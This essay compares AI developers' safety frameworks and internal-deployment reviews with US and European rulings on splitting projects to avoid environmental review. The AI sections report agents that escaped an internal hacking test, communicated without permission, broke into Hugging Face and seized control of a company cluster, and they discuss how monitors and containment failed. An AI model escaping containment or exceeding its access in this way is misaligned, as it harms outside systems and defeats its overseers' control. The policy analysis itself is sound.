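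The framework's wording, especially in the appendix, supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI may well have intended what it later described, but outsiders can hold a company to a framework only if its meaning is taken from the text they can read.

### What became of the complaint and the wording

The complaint has led to no public ruling under California's SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

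Three months later, on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but names the new document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. The new document's sections on hacking and safety mitigations do not contain the disputed requirement, and it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases". A similar complaint about a later model would have to be based on this looser text.

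In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). The attack shows how quickly an assumption that models lack autonomy can go out of date, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

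The attack also started a new argument over the framework's wording, about whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have done so. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but conceded that the phrase might require more severe flaws than the ones the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

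Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tighter safeguards during development, the attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach Critical. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted a burdensome delay that summer, which counts against the idea that it will always choose the least burdensome reading.

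### Categories that the developer defines

In all three cases, the developer wrote the rule, decided which category the model belonged to, and publicly explained that decision only during or after the model's release. OpenAI withheld a severe-risk report on GPT-4.1 and did not apply safeguards that GPT-5.3-Codex arguably required. xAI deserves some credit for running the test on Grok Code Fast 1 and publishing an embarrassing result, but the result did not affect the release.

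The texts also differed in how much room they left for excluding a model. OpenAI's promise used the term "frontier model" without defining it, so the company could define it narrowly without contradicting anything it had written. The condition about autonomy appeared in the right table but in the wrong column. xAI's exception for coding models did not appear in its framework.

When other ways of interpreting an unclear contract term fail, courts may read it against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. Under AI developers' frameworks, the developer that wrote the wording normally decides what it means. OpenAI's leaders appoint its Safety Advisory Group, can overrule it, and can make decisions without it, although the board may reverse those decisions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework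 does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody writing a framework in April 2025 could have foreseen every model of the following year, and a rule that suits chatbots may not suit coding agents. A developer that finds its rule unsuitable can change it openly before the next release and explain why. An exception announced together with a failing score is harder to trust, even when the reasoning is good, because readers cannot tell whether the developer would have made the same exception for a model that passed.

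However, precise wording has a disadvantage for the developer, because it makes violations easier to see. Anyone could see that xAI's 71.9% was above its 50% limit, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex required a close reading of a table and an appendix. xAI's limit was the clearest of the three rules, and it was no longer in place ten months after the company exceeded it.

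## Models used inside the company before public release

Developers tie many of their reviews to public release, so a model that customers cannot use yet may fall outside a safety rule without the developer having to argue that it does. OpenAI and xAI had to make that argument for certain models.

Developers have sound reasons to tie safety evaluations to public release. Release has a clear date and gives people outside the company access to the model, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, cannot take them back. Safety frameworks also began mainly as protection against misuse, and customers cannot misuse a model they don't have access to. But before release, staff may already have used the model to write code, run experiments and test other models, with access to the company's own systems and often with fewer safeguards than the public version will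 have.

Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He added that the tests companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how they have actually used it. Chan named no case, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests while running without the usual public safeguards.

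### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic require

Google ties its full evaluation to release outside the company, but its rules on safeguards depend on the type of danger. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, which covers weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before deploying the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Google DeepMind reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by employees. For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, Google must also find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment".

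This distinction makes sense because an employee who has passed a background check is unlikely to want a biological weapon, while a misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious user and may be able to reach more sensitive systems inside the company than outside it.

However, the internal safeguards apply only once Google knows that a model has reached a threshold. Google assesses versions during development "as appropriate", and for AI research it can also look at how much its own work has sped up. Even so, a model it never plans to release might never get a full evaluation. Google also treats hacking purely as a misuse risk, so a model able to break out of a test environment would need no extra deployment safeguards inside the company unless it also reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment. The lowest of these thresholds covers models that understand their situation and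 can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a broader written scope, which includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the limit of what AI can do. At the High level, though, only the hacking category lists protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, the requirement at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A model rated High for speeding up AI research needs only security controls, even though it would do that work mostly inside OpenAI. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans to release the model.

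In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that Anthropic's safety framework had so far taken effect mainly against human misuse. Their report was practice for later obligations on misalignment, and it covered both internal and external use of two Claude models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Because Anthropic issues risk reports periodically, a review no longer has to wait for a release. But the company first decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include, even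 though the review is partly meant to assess that risk.

### The July 2026 break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from an internal hacking test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. A review that begins only when a company prepares a release would not have covered that model.

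OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores. It also had not extended its monitoring to these tests, although it already monitored many large training runs and most internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved those monitors partly by using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

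Only some safeguards would have interfered with the test. The models' tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the scaffold and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product, but those instructions might also have hidden some of the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. A monitor that only watches does not have this drawback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company later tested its Astra model on the same kind of task with the safeguards in "observation-only mode".

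Better monitoring would have helped only if staff acted on the alerts. In late May, staff noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alert to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found a serious compromise of its own systems on July 5, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until July 20, a week after the worst of it.

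The outside investigation also had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only July 7 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That week included the attack on Hugging Face, but not the June 27 decision or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research computers. For those two events, readers have only the account in OpenAI's technical report.

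### Whether the prototype had reached the Critical level

The experts who told Nolan that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached Critical were relying on a definition that a model can meet in either of two ways. One involves finding unknown flaws, and Johnston's doubt about the phrase "all severity levels" affects only that one. The other is to devise a new attack strategy and carry it out against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The break-in fits this second description fairly well, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

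OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face was not well enough defended to count. It could also have argued that the ability belonged to a large group of agents, since it later wrote that the agents, by pooling their work, went well beyond what one could do alone. The second argument would be hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI commits to testing models with the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings.

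OpenAI made neither argument to Nolan. It said only that a review was under way and that it would publish a report, and it later promised to take the results to its safety committees under the framework. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High, but it did not name the prototype. In September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the prototype never received that rating.

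By then the rating would have had little effect on the prototype, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by July 25. But it might have affected other models, since a Critical finding in July would have raised the question of safeguards for any model of similar strength still in development, about two weeks before OpenAI reached that point with Astra.

After internal tests in early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused the internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. This partial pause satisfies the framework's rule on halting development only if the controls OpenAI announced on August 7 amount to a Critical standard of safeguards. The rule's wording helps OpenAI because it requires the company to specify the safeguards but does not mention finishing them.

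The company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and concluded on September 1 that Astra met the threshold. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after finding that Astra might already have reached it.

OpenAI said that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But another internal model from the same family was involved in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own research computers, in which agents gained full administrator control of a cluster. OpenAI counts that model as distinct from Astra because it had different post-training. Under Google's definition, the two might be versions of one model if they share an original training run.

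### The case for a lighter internal review

A developer can argue that an internal model needs less scrutiny because it has few users and the company knows who they are. Google's framework allows for the possibility that small, private deployments pose substantially less risk than public ones. The company also controls the setting in which the model is used and can shut it down. A training run produces many checkpoints, and if each one went through pre-release testing, which involves outside evaluators and takes weeks, most would be obsolete before the results arrived.

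The July events count heavily against the argument that a model with few users poses little risk. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype, but METR and Redwood found 1,200 agents communicating without permission, 700 of which joined the attack. The number of people with access is a reasonable guide to the risk of misuse, but the risk from misalignment depends more on the number of agents and the systems they can reach.

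The argument from a controlled setting also proved weak. OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped. A company running a hacking test does not yet know how well the model can hack, so it cannot be sure the environment will contain the model.

The objection about speed is stronger. Running full pre-release hacking tests on every checkpoint would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during such a test. More tests in the same environment would have given the agents more chances to escape. OpenAI needed stronger containment, monitoring of the tests themselves, and staff with clear instructions to stop a run. Once a company has these in place, it can apply them to every checkpoint without repeating the full evaluation.

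Monitoring is still expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and reports long delays to its research. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during development, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said smaller developers might struggle with the costs of such a requirement.

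Reviewing each training run would be a compromise between testing every checkpoint and waiting until release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company had just disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reported, so the controls it added over the summer had not been enough to prevent it.

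### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from the internal version of the report for the review. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 15, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its most capable model on that date was Model 2, which was unreleased.

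METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But it described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

METR agreed that the risk was low because of the model's limited ability, so the conclusion may not hold for the next model, which may not have the same limits. If the conclusion had been based on good safeguards, it might carry over to a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards. The review came out three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic's staff may have been using stronger models by then.

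METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did disclose some unflattering facts, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR has also piloted a review that starts from internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the misalignment risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended on March 16, about eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another.

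## United States rulings on splitting a project to avoid review

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves which models and uses their reviews cover. American government agencies similarly decide what their environmental reviews of roads, railways and pipelines cover, but opponents can challenge those decisions in court. Judges have been ruling on projects split into parts since the early 1970s.

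### Levels of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a full environmental impact statement, which examines effects and alternatives in detail, only for major federal actions with significant effects. Other projects get a lighter review. If a project belongs to a category that normally has no significant effects, the agency can give it a categorical exclusion and skip detailed study. If no exclusion applies and the agency is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it writes a short public document called an environmental assessment to decide. If it decides they would not be, it issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. Otherwise it must prepare the full statement.

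Agencies judge whether effects are significant one project at a time, so each part of a divided project may get only a short assessment and a finding of no significant impact. An agency may welcome this as much as the sponsor does, since it can write less and decide sooner. The courts' rule against segmentation is meant to prevent projects from avoiding fuller review this way.

A plaintiff who wins a segmentation case usually gets a broader study, after which the agency may approve the same project again. Judges normally overturn an agency's choice of scope only if it was arbitrary, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave a reason that the evidence contradicts.

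### A road built to reach timber

*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a gravel road into Jersey Jack, a roadless part of Idaho's Nezperce National Forest. It was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The US Forest Service wanted the road so that it could sell timber there, and was therefore reviewing its own project. The area lay beside the Salmon River, between two wilderness areas, in a corridor that wildlife officials had identified for the recovery of the endangered Rocky Mountain gray wolf.

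In 1974, the Forest Service said it would not develop roadless areas in the forest until it had written a plan for each, with a full impact statement. It wrote ten plans, but none for Jersey Jack, then switched to a single plan for the whole forest. That plan was still unfinished when the case reached the appeals court. For the road, the Forest Service prepared an environmental assessment that covered only the road, and in February 1981 it found no significant impact. By the end of June 1982, it had approved two timber sales and assessed a third. Each sale had its own assessment and its own finding of no significant impact, and none of these documents considered the road and the logging together.

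The Forest Service argued that the sales were too uncertain and too far in the future to study along with the road. The trial judge agreed, writing that a joint statement "would require needless speculation". The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered a full statement on the combined effects before the Forest Service could approve the road.

The court relied on a 1978 regulation from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees NEPA. The regulation required agencies to study connected actions in the same impact statement. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need an impact statement, if one could not or would not go ahead without the other, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

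Hapke (1985), a lawyer at the department that runs the Forest Service, writes in *Thomas v. Peterson*, an article on the ruling, that the agency's own documents showed the connection between the road and the timber sales. The assessment of the road listed access to timber over the next 20 years as the reason for building it, and the cost-benefit analysis counted timber as the only significant benefit. The sales could not happen without the road, and in the court's words "the road would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales". The court also rejected the argument about uncertainty, reasoning that if the sales were certain enough to justify building the road, they were certain enough to study.

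Studying the sales later would not have been enough, because "building the road swings the balance decidedly in favor of timber sales". The plaintiffs claimed that the road would cost more than the timber was worth. Suppose, for example, that the road costs $5 million and the timber would bring in $4 million. Before construction, the whole plan loses $1 million, even without counting the harm to the river. Once the road is built, the $5 million is already spent, so selling the timber looks like a $4 million gain. An agency that studied the logging only at that point would need to find more than $4 million worth of harm to justify rejecting the sales.

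The same reasoning can apply to a categorical exclusion, the lightest level of review. Environmental Law Reporter's *Alpine Lakes Protection Soc'y v. U.S. Forest Serv* summarises a case in which the Forest Service had given one to a timber company's access road. Because the road's only purpose was to serve the company's operations, the court held that the agency had to consider the logging when deciding how closely to review the road.

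### The first four miles of a subway

In Thomas, neither part made sense without the other. But many large projects begin with a part that would be worth building even if nothing followed, and courts had been dealing with these since the highway cases of the 1970s. In one case that Hapke describes, Iowa had a 20-year plan for nearly 2,000 miles of highway and asked for federal money to build seven of them. A study of the whole plan would have been expensive and not very informative, because most of the plan was tentative, but a study of only seven miles would have left out the combined effect. In 1973, the appeals court adopted a test of independent utility, under which a segment could have its own impact statement if it would serve a purpose without the rest. The court found that even the 14-mile segment the trial judge had chosen failed this test.

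In *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Ralph L. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this test to the Los Angeles subway. The local transit district had planned an 18.6-mile line from downtown to North Hollywood, and a full impact statement covered it in 1983. The next year, the federal government cut its funding for local transit so sharply that it could not promise money for the full line or for an 8.8-mile version. The district then proposed to build just the first four miles. The federal transit agency wrote an environmental assessment of the four-mile line and found no significant impact.

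Four months later, methane exploded in a neighbourhood on the planned route, several miles beyond the end of the short line. Congress barred federal money for the subway unless the district agreed not to tunnel through the danger zone, so the district had to abandon the original route. By June 1986, it was considering four replacements, all beginning with the same four miles.

Taxpayers Watchdog sued to stop $225.6 million in federal funding for the four-mile segment. It argued that the segment had always been the first part of a longer line, so the government had to consider the whole system, even though nobody yet knew where the rest would go. The court agreed that it had been planned that way but ruled for the government. It considered whether the segment had logical end points, had substantial independent utility, left alternatives open, and avoided irretrievably committing federal money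 to closely related projects.

The short line did well on the first two factors. It ran from the main railway station through the business district to a densely populated area, connected with other rail and bus lines, and would cut the time needed to cross the business district by a quarter. Even if the line were never extended, people would still use it. Taxpayers Watchdog offered no evidence to the contrary.

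The line also left alternatives open, since the district could choose among four possible extensions or build none of them. However, a California law required the district to start building a subway in the San Fernando Valley within a year of starting the short line, and the federal funding contract required it to plan an extension. The court replied that neither could force the federal government to pay for more construction without another NEPA review. That is legally correct, but it leaves out the pressure federal officials would face if they later had to refuse money for an extension that state law required.

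The court acknowledged that studying overly narrow segments can give a misleading picture of the whole, but saw no sign of that here. Taxpayers Watchdog did not dispute the quality of either the original statement or the later assessment. A full study had already covered the four miles, and the main change was that a station in the middle of the planned line would now be the last stop. The ruling therefore gives limited support to a sponsor whose first segment has never had a full review.

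### Four upgrades to one pipeline

Sponsors lost on the same factors in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owned a line from the 1950s that carried gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. The company increased the capacity of the line's eastern half by laying wider pipe beside the old pipe and connecting the two. It divided the work into four projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, reviewed each one separately.

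The case concerned the third of the four projects, known as the Northeast Project. FERC received the application in March 2011, found no significant impact that November and approved the project in May 2012. The table shows the status of the other three projects during that period.

| Project | New pipe | Status during FERC's review of the Northeast Project |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles | Under construction until November 2011 |
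| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles | Also under review for the first six months |
| Northeast Project | 40 miles | Under review |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles | Also under review for the last six months |

The 300 Line Project had left seven gaps where only the old pipe ran, and the three later projects filled them. Opponents estimated that the Northeast Project cleared 265 acres of forest and that all four projects permanently removed 628 acres, so how FERC divided the work could affect whether the loss looked significant.

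FERC mainly argued that each project stood alone because each added capacity that the company had sold under separate contracts. The court was unconvinced because all the gas passed through every new section, with no branches on the way. No customer therefore took gas from the Northeast Project in particular. The contracts were also weak evidence, because FERC's own policy required a company to line up customers before it expanded. FERC's reasoning would have allowed the company to split the work into hundred-yard projects, provided it signed a contract for each.

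FERC also argued that one end point was no more logical than another. The court had accepted a similar argument in 1987, when it allowed a separate review of work on a highway near Washington. Every segment of a road network helps traffic on many others, so if that were enough to join projects, no road project would be independent. But the pipeline was a single line between two places, and the court compared it to a highway between two major cities, where end points are easier to identify. If no end point on the pipeline was more logical than another, that suggested the work was all one project.

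The projects were just as closely linked financially. The 300 Line Project added 350,000 units of daily capacity with about 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Project built on that work, so it added 636,000 units with only 40 miles, nearly six times as much capacity per mile. Tennessee Gas made this point to FERC when it asked to combine the costs of the two projects in its prices. An earlier contract with one customer also allowed the price to be adjusted if the company later built a project of this kind. The court concluded, "Even if the Northeast Project has utility, it is plainly not independent utility."

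The court wrote that if the 300 Line Project had gone into service a decade earlier, the gap would have supported FERC's view that the projects were independent. But within about a year, all four projects were under FERC's review or under construction, and members of the public had pointed out the connection. Tennessee Gas argued that it had not known at the outset that it was beginning a series. The court accepted that this might be true, but said that FERC knew about the series by the time it reviewed the Northeast Project.

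The three judges agreed on the result but not entirely on the reason. Judge Brown would have relied only on FERC's failure to study the projects' cumulative effects, and wanted to stay out of the "murky waters of backwards-looking segmentation review". Judge Silberman also thought the failure to study cumulative effects was the stronger ground, but joined the main opinion because it emphasized timing.

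The court sent the case back to FERC to reconsider segmentation and cumulative effects. By then, Tennessee Gas had built all four projects, so a wider study could no longer help anyone choose a different route.

### Three upgrades that FERC could review separately

Four years later, opponents of another pipeline made the same argument and lost. Algonquin Gas Transmission planned three expansions of its system between New Jersey and Massachusetts. The D.C. Circuit's *City of Boston Delegation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2018) concerned the first, the $972 million AIM project, for which FERC had prepared a full impact statement. The court dismissed the petition from the Boston politicians named in the title because they had not shown that the project harmed them, but it considered the segmentation claim from the nearby town of Dedham and environmental groups.

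FERC approved AIM in March 2015. Algonquin applied for the second expansion, Atlantic Bridge, seven months later. Algonquin never filed a full application for the third, Access Northeast, and withdrew it from FERC's preliminary process in June 2017. The court therefore found that FERC had not been considering the projects at the same time.

The court also found that Algonquin's projects did not depend on one another. Algonquin had sold the new capacity in separate rounds, with different prices, start dates and mostly different customers. Separate contracts had not helped Tennessee Gas's case, but its documents showed that one project lowered the cost of another, and all its gas ran through a single chain of new pipe. The court cited no comparable evidence about Algonquin.

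Later events supported FERC's choice. Algonquin cut the planned capacity of Atlantic Bridge by nearly 40% and the length of pipe it would replace by 88%. A joint statement based on the plans of early 2015 would have greatly exaggerated the effects of Atlantic Bridge and might have described a third project that never happened.

The court's treatment of timing is more open to question. It accepted that Atlantic Bridge's effects were reasonably foreseeable during the AIM review, and FERC had discussed them in the AIM statement months before Algonquin applied for Atlantic Bridge. Yet the court did not require FERC to review the two projects together. The date on which the court considered the AIM review finished also mattered. Opponents had asked FERC to reconsider its approval of AIM, and FERC did not turn them down until January 2016, three months after it received the Atlantic Bridge application.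 If the court had counted that period as part of the AIM review, the two reviews would have overlapped.

A company chooses when to apply, so it can avoid an overlap by waiting for one approval before it files the next application. There is no evidence that Algonquin did this. The court answered that reviews of later projects can cover the combined effects once these are better known. For example, FERC's assessment of Atlantic Bridge considered the effects of Access Northeast, whose details had become clearer since the AIM review. The agency eventually documents all the effects this way, but only after it has approved the first project and has fewer choices left. FERC also prepared an environmental assessment for Atlantic Bridge instead of a full environmental impact statement, though the project was much smaller by then.

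The D.C. Circuit had accepted this kind of sequence before. Environmental Law Reporter's *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Interstate Commerce Comm'n* (1982) reports that the court allowed separate reviews of two connecting railway lines in Wyoming because the government had approved the first line before the company proposed the second.

### What each test can miss

The tests overlap, and courts often use several in one case. Each concerns a different kind of link between the parts of a project, so a sponsor can pass some and fail others.

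| Test | What the court asks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connected actions | Does one part trigger, need or justify another? | A part that makes the next one likely without automatically triggering it |
| Independent utility | Would this part serve a purpose if nothing else followed? | A useful part that also makes the next one hard to refuse |
| Logical end points | Does the part begin and end at sensible places? | A divided project on a network, where almost any junction seems sensible |
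| Open alternatives | Can planners still choose a different next part, or none? | Alternatives that are still legal but have become much more expensive |
| Committed funds | Does approval bind federal money to the next part? | Commitments by a state or a company |
| Overlap in time | Was the agency considering the parts together? | A sponsor that files each application after the last approval |

The hardest cases involve a part that is useful alone but makes the next part almost inevitable. In Hapke's example, the Army Corps of Engineers planned to replace and enlarge one of a series of locks on the Mississippi. A modern lock would help river traffic even if the others stayed as they were, so it had independent utility. But ships could make full use of its extra size only after the Corps had enlarged the rest, and an expensive lock working below capacity would have been a strong argument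 for enlarging them. The trial court asked how far the first lock committed the government to the others, which favored studying them together. If it had asked about independent utility instead, it would probably have allowed a separate study.

Hapke found that courts before 1978 often seemed to choose between these two questions according to the result they wanted. Judges could also disagree about the answer to the same question, as they did in *Piedmont Heights Civic Club v. Moreland*, the case from which the D.C. Circuit took its four factors. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the majority thought that each of three related highway segments could serve its purpose alone, while a dissenting judge thought that none could.

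The connected actions rule does not fully solve the problem of the lock. It covers a part of a project that "automatically" triggers another, but building one larger lock does not automatically trigger work on its neighbours. A judge could try to apply the rule's wording about interdependent parts of a larger action, but the Corps would reply that the first lock was justified without the larger plan. The court in Thomas could avoid this difficulty because the road had no significant use apart from the timber.

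One project can also depend on another that doesn't depend on it. The 300 Line Project might well have been worth building alone, since it had its own customers and added substantial capacity, but the Northeast Project relied on it for much of its value. An agency could therefore have been right to review the 300 Line Project by itself at the time, and still have needed to include it in the review of the Northeast Project. Asking about independent utility only at the beginning would miss the later project's dependence on the earlier one.

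None of the tests depends on the sponsor's motive. Environmental Law Reporter's *Macht v. Skinner* (1989) describes a Maryland light rail project that the state had divided so that it could build some sections without federal money. The court found that the state was "clearly trying to circumvent NEPA compliance", but refused to halt construction because the project had logical end points, had independent utility and left alternatives open. Hapke mentions a New Jersey court that upheld a finding of no significant impact for half of a wetlands development that the developer had deliberately split to avoid an impact statement. Both were trial court decisions, which carry less weight than the appeals rulings. In the Delaware Riverkeeper case, FERC lost even though Tennessee Gas may have divided its work in good faith.

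Because courts ignore motive, they can catch accidental splits as well as deliberate ones, but a sponsor with good lawyers can also design a split to pass the tests, for instance by giving each part its own customers and leaving a gap between applications.

### Segmentation claims since 2025

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* 8–0 (Kranz and Perls 2025). According to *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson 2026), the Court's central holding was that agencies need not study the effects of "separate projects" outside their authority. Whether two projects are separate now matters more, because an agency may be able to leave out the next project's effects altogether by treating it as separate.

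The Supreme Court left the rule against segmentation in place. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County* points to a passage on projects that may be "interrelated and close in time and place", such as a ski resort and adjacent housing built at the same time. But Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* (2025) notes that judges must defer to the agency even on whether two projects are related closely enough to need a joint review.

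Agencies have mostly won in court since Seven County. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 decisions published in 2025 after the ruling, on all kinds of NEPA claim, and agencies won all but one. It also counted four NEPA cases in 2025 with claims about segmentation or connected actions, and agencies won all four. That count includes the months before the ruling, and four cases are too few to show that the ruling changed the outcomes.

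Plaintiffs have also lost the regulation defining connected actions, which the Thomas and Delaware Riverkeeper rulings relied on. GlobalELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations in early 2025 and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. In Delaware Riverkeeper, the D.C. Circuit had insisted that agencies start from the definition of connected actions when they decide the scope of a review.

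Courts created the independent utility test before the regulation existed, so the test could survive without it. The Supreme Court's 1976 ruling in Kleppe v. Sierra Club could too. It held that an agency must consider proposals together if they are before it at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. FERC had lost on independent utility as well as under the regulation, so opponents of a pipeline like Tennessee Gas's would still have an argument, though judges now have stronger instructions to defer to the agency. GlobalELR expects the combined effect of Seven County and the new rules to take time to appear in the case law, because agencies must first complete reviews under those rules and opponents must then challenge the reviews.

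## Size thresholds, upgrades and later phases in European and Californian rulings

Courts applying the American tests mostly look for a link between the parts of a project, such as a road built only to reach timber. But unrelated small projects can also do great harm together, and a sponsor can describe major construction as an improvement or leave a planned expansion out of its first review. Courts in Europe and California have ruled on each of these problems.

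The European rules began with a 1985 directive, a law that each member state must write into its own legislation. It requires an environmental assessment before the authorities approve any project likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location. Some projects, such as motorways and large airports, always need an assessment. For others, including forestry and peat extraction, member states may set thresholds. The European Court of Justice (CJEU) has the final say on what the directive means.

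### Irish bogs and thresholds based on size

Ireland's thresholds were 70 hectares for new forest, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took Ireland to court, arguing that smaller projects could do serious damage in a sensitive place or in combination with others. The European Court of Justice agreed on both points in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999).

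An area threshold applies the same limit to all kinds of land. Planting trees on a living blanket bog involves ploughing, draining and fertilising it, which destroys the bog, so a small plantation there may do more harm than a large one on ordinary farmland. Ireland argued that its conservation laws already protected the valuable bogs, but the Court found nothing in the directive that exempted protected places from assessment. It held that a state exceeds its discretion if it sets thresholds by size alone and ignores a project's nature and location. The compute thresholds in some AI laws, which measure the computing power used to train a model, are open to the same objection.

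As an example of combined effects, the Commission pointed to the Burren, a limestone area in County Clare with rare plants and many archaeological remains. A 1996 survey had found 59 recent sites where people had levelled the rock with bulldozers or cleared scrub to make pasture. The sites averaged just over four hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold, but together they covered 256 hectares. Ireland called this insignificant in an area of about 30,000 hectares. The Court thought the combined effects were likely to be significant, and nobody had assessed any of the work. Ireland had also never required an assessment for peat extraction, although machinery had turned small-scale cutting into an industry.

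Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved anyone abused the thresholds. The Court answered that it was judging the law's wording, which let harmful projects escape assessment, and that the Commission did not have to wait for damage to occur. A critic could likewise argue from the text of an AI developer's safety framework that dangerous releases can escape testing.

Ireland's best argument was that families had cut turf for their own fires for generations, and an assessment could cost more than the turf was worth. The Court suggested several thresholds, varying with the type of project and its location, so a state could set a low limit for a rare bog and a higher one elsewhere without having to assess every small plot.

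### Six plantations of 65 hectares

Ireland's forestry rule gave some protection against splitting by adding together adjacent areas that the same applicant had planted within three years. In an invented example, developers want to plant 390 hectares of a 400-hectare bog, and the rule requires an assessment once the counted area exceeds 70 hectares.

| How the planting is divided | Largest area the rule counts | Assessment required? |
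|---|---|---|
| One developer plants 390 hectares at once | 390 hectares | Yes |
| One developer plants six adjacent plots of 65 hectares within three years | 130 hectares at the second plot | Yes, from the second plot |
| One developer plants an adjacent plot of 65 hectares every four years | 65 hectares | No |
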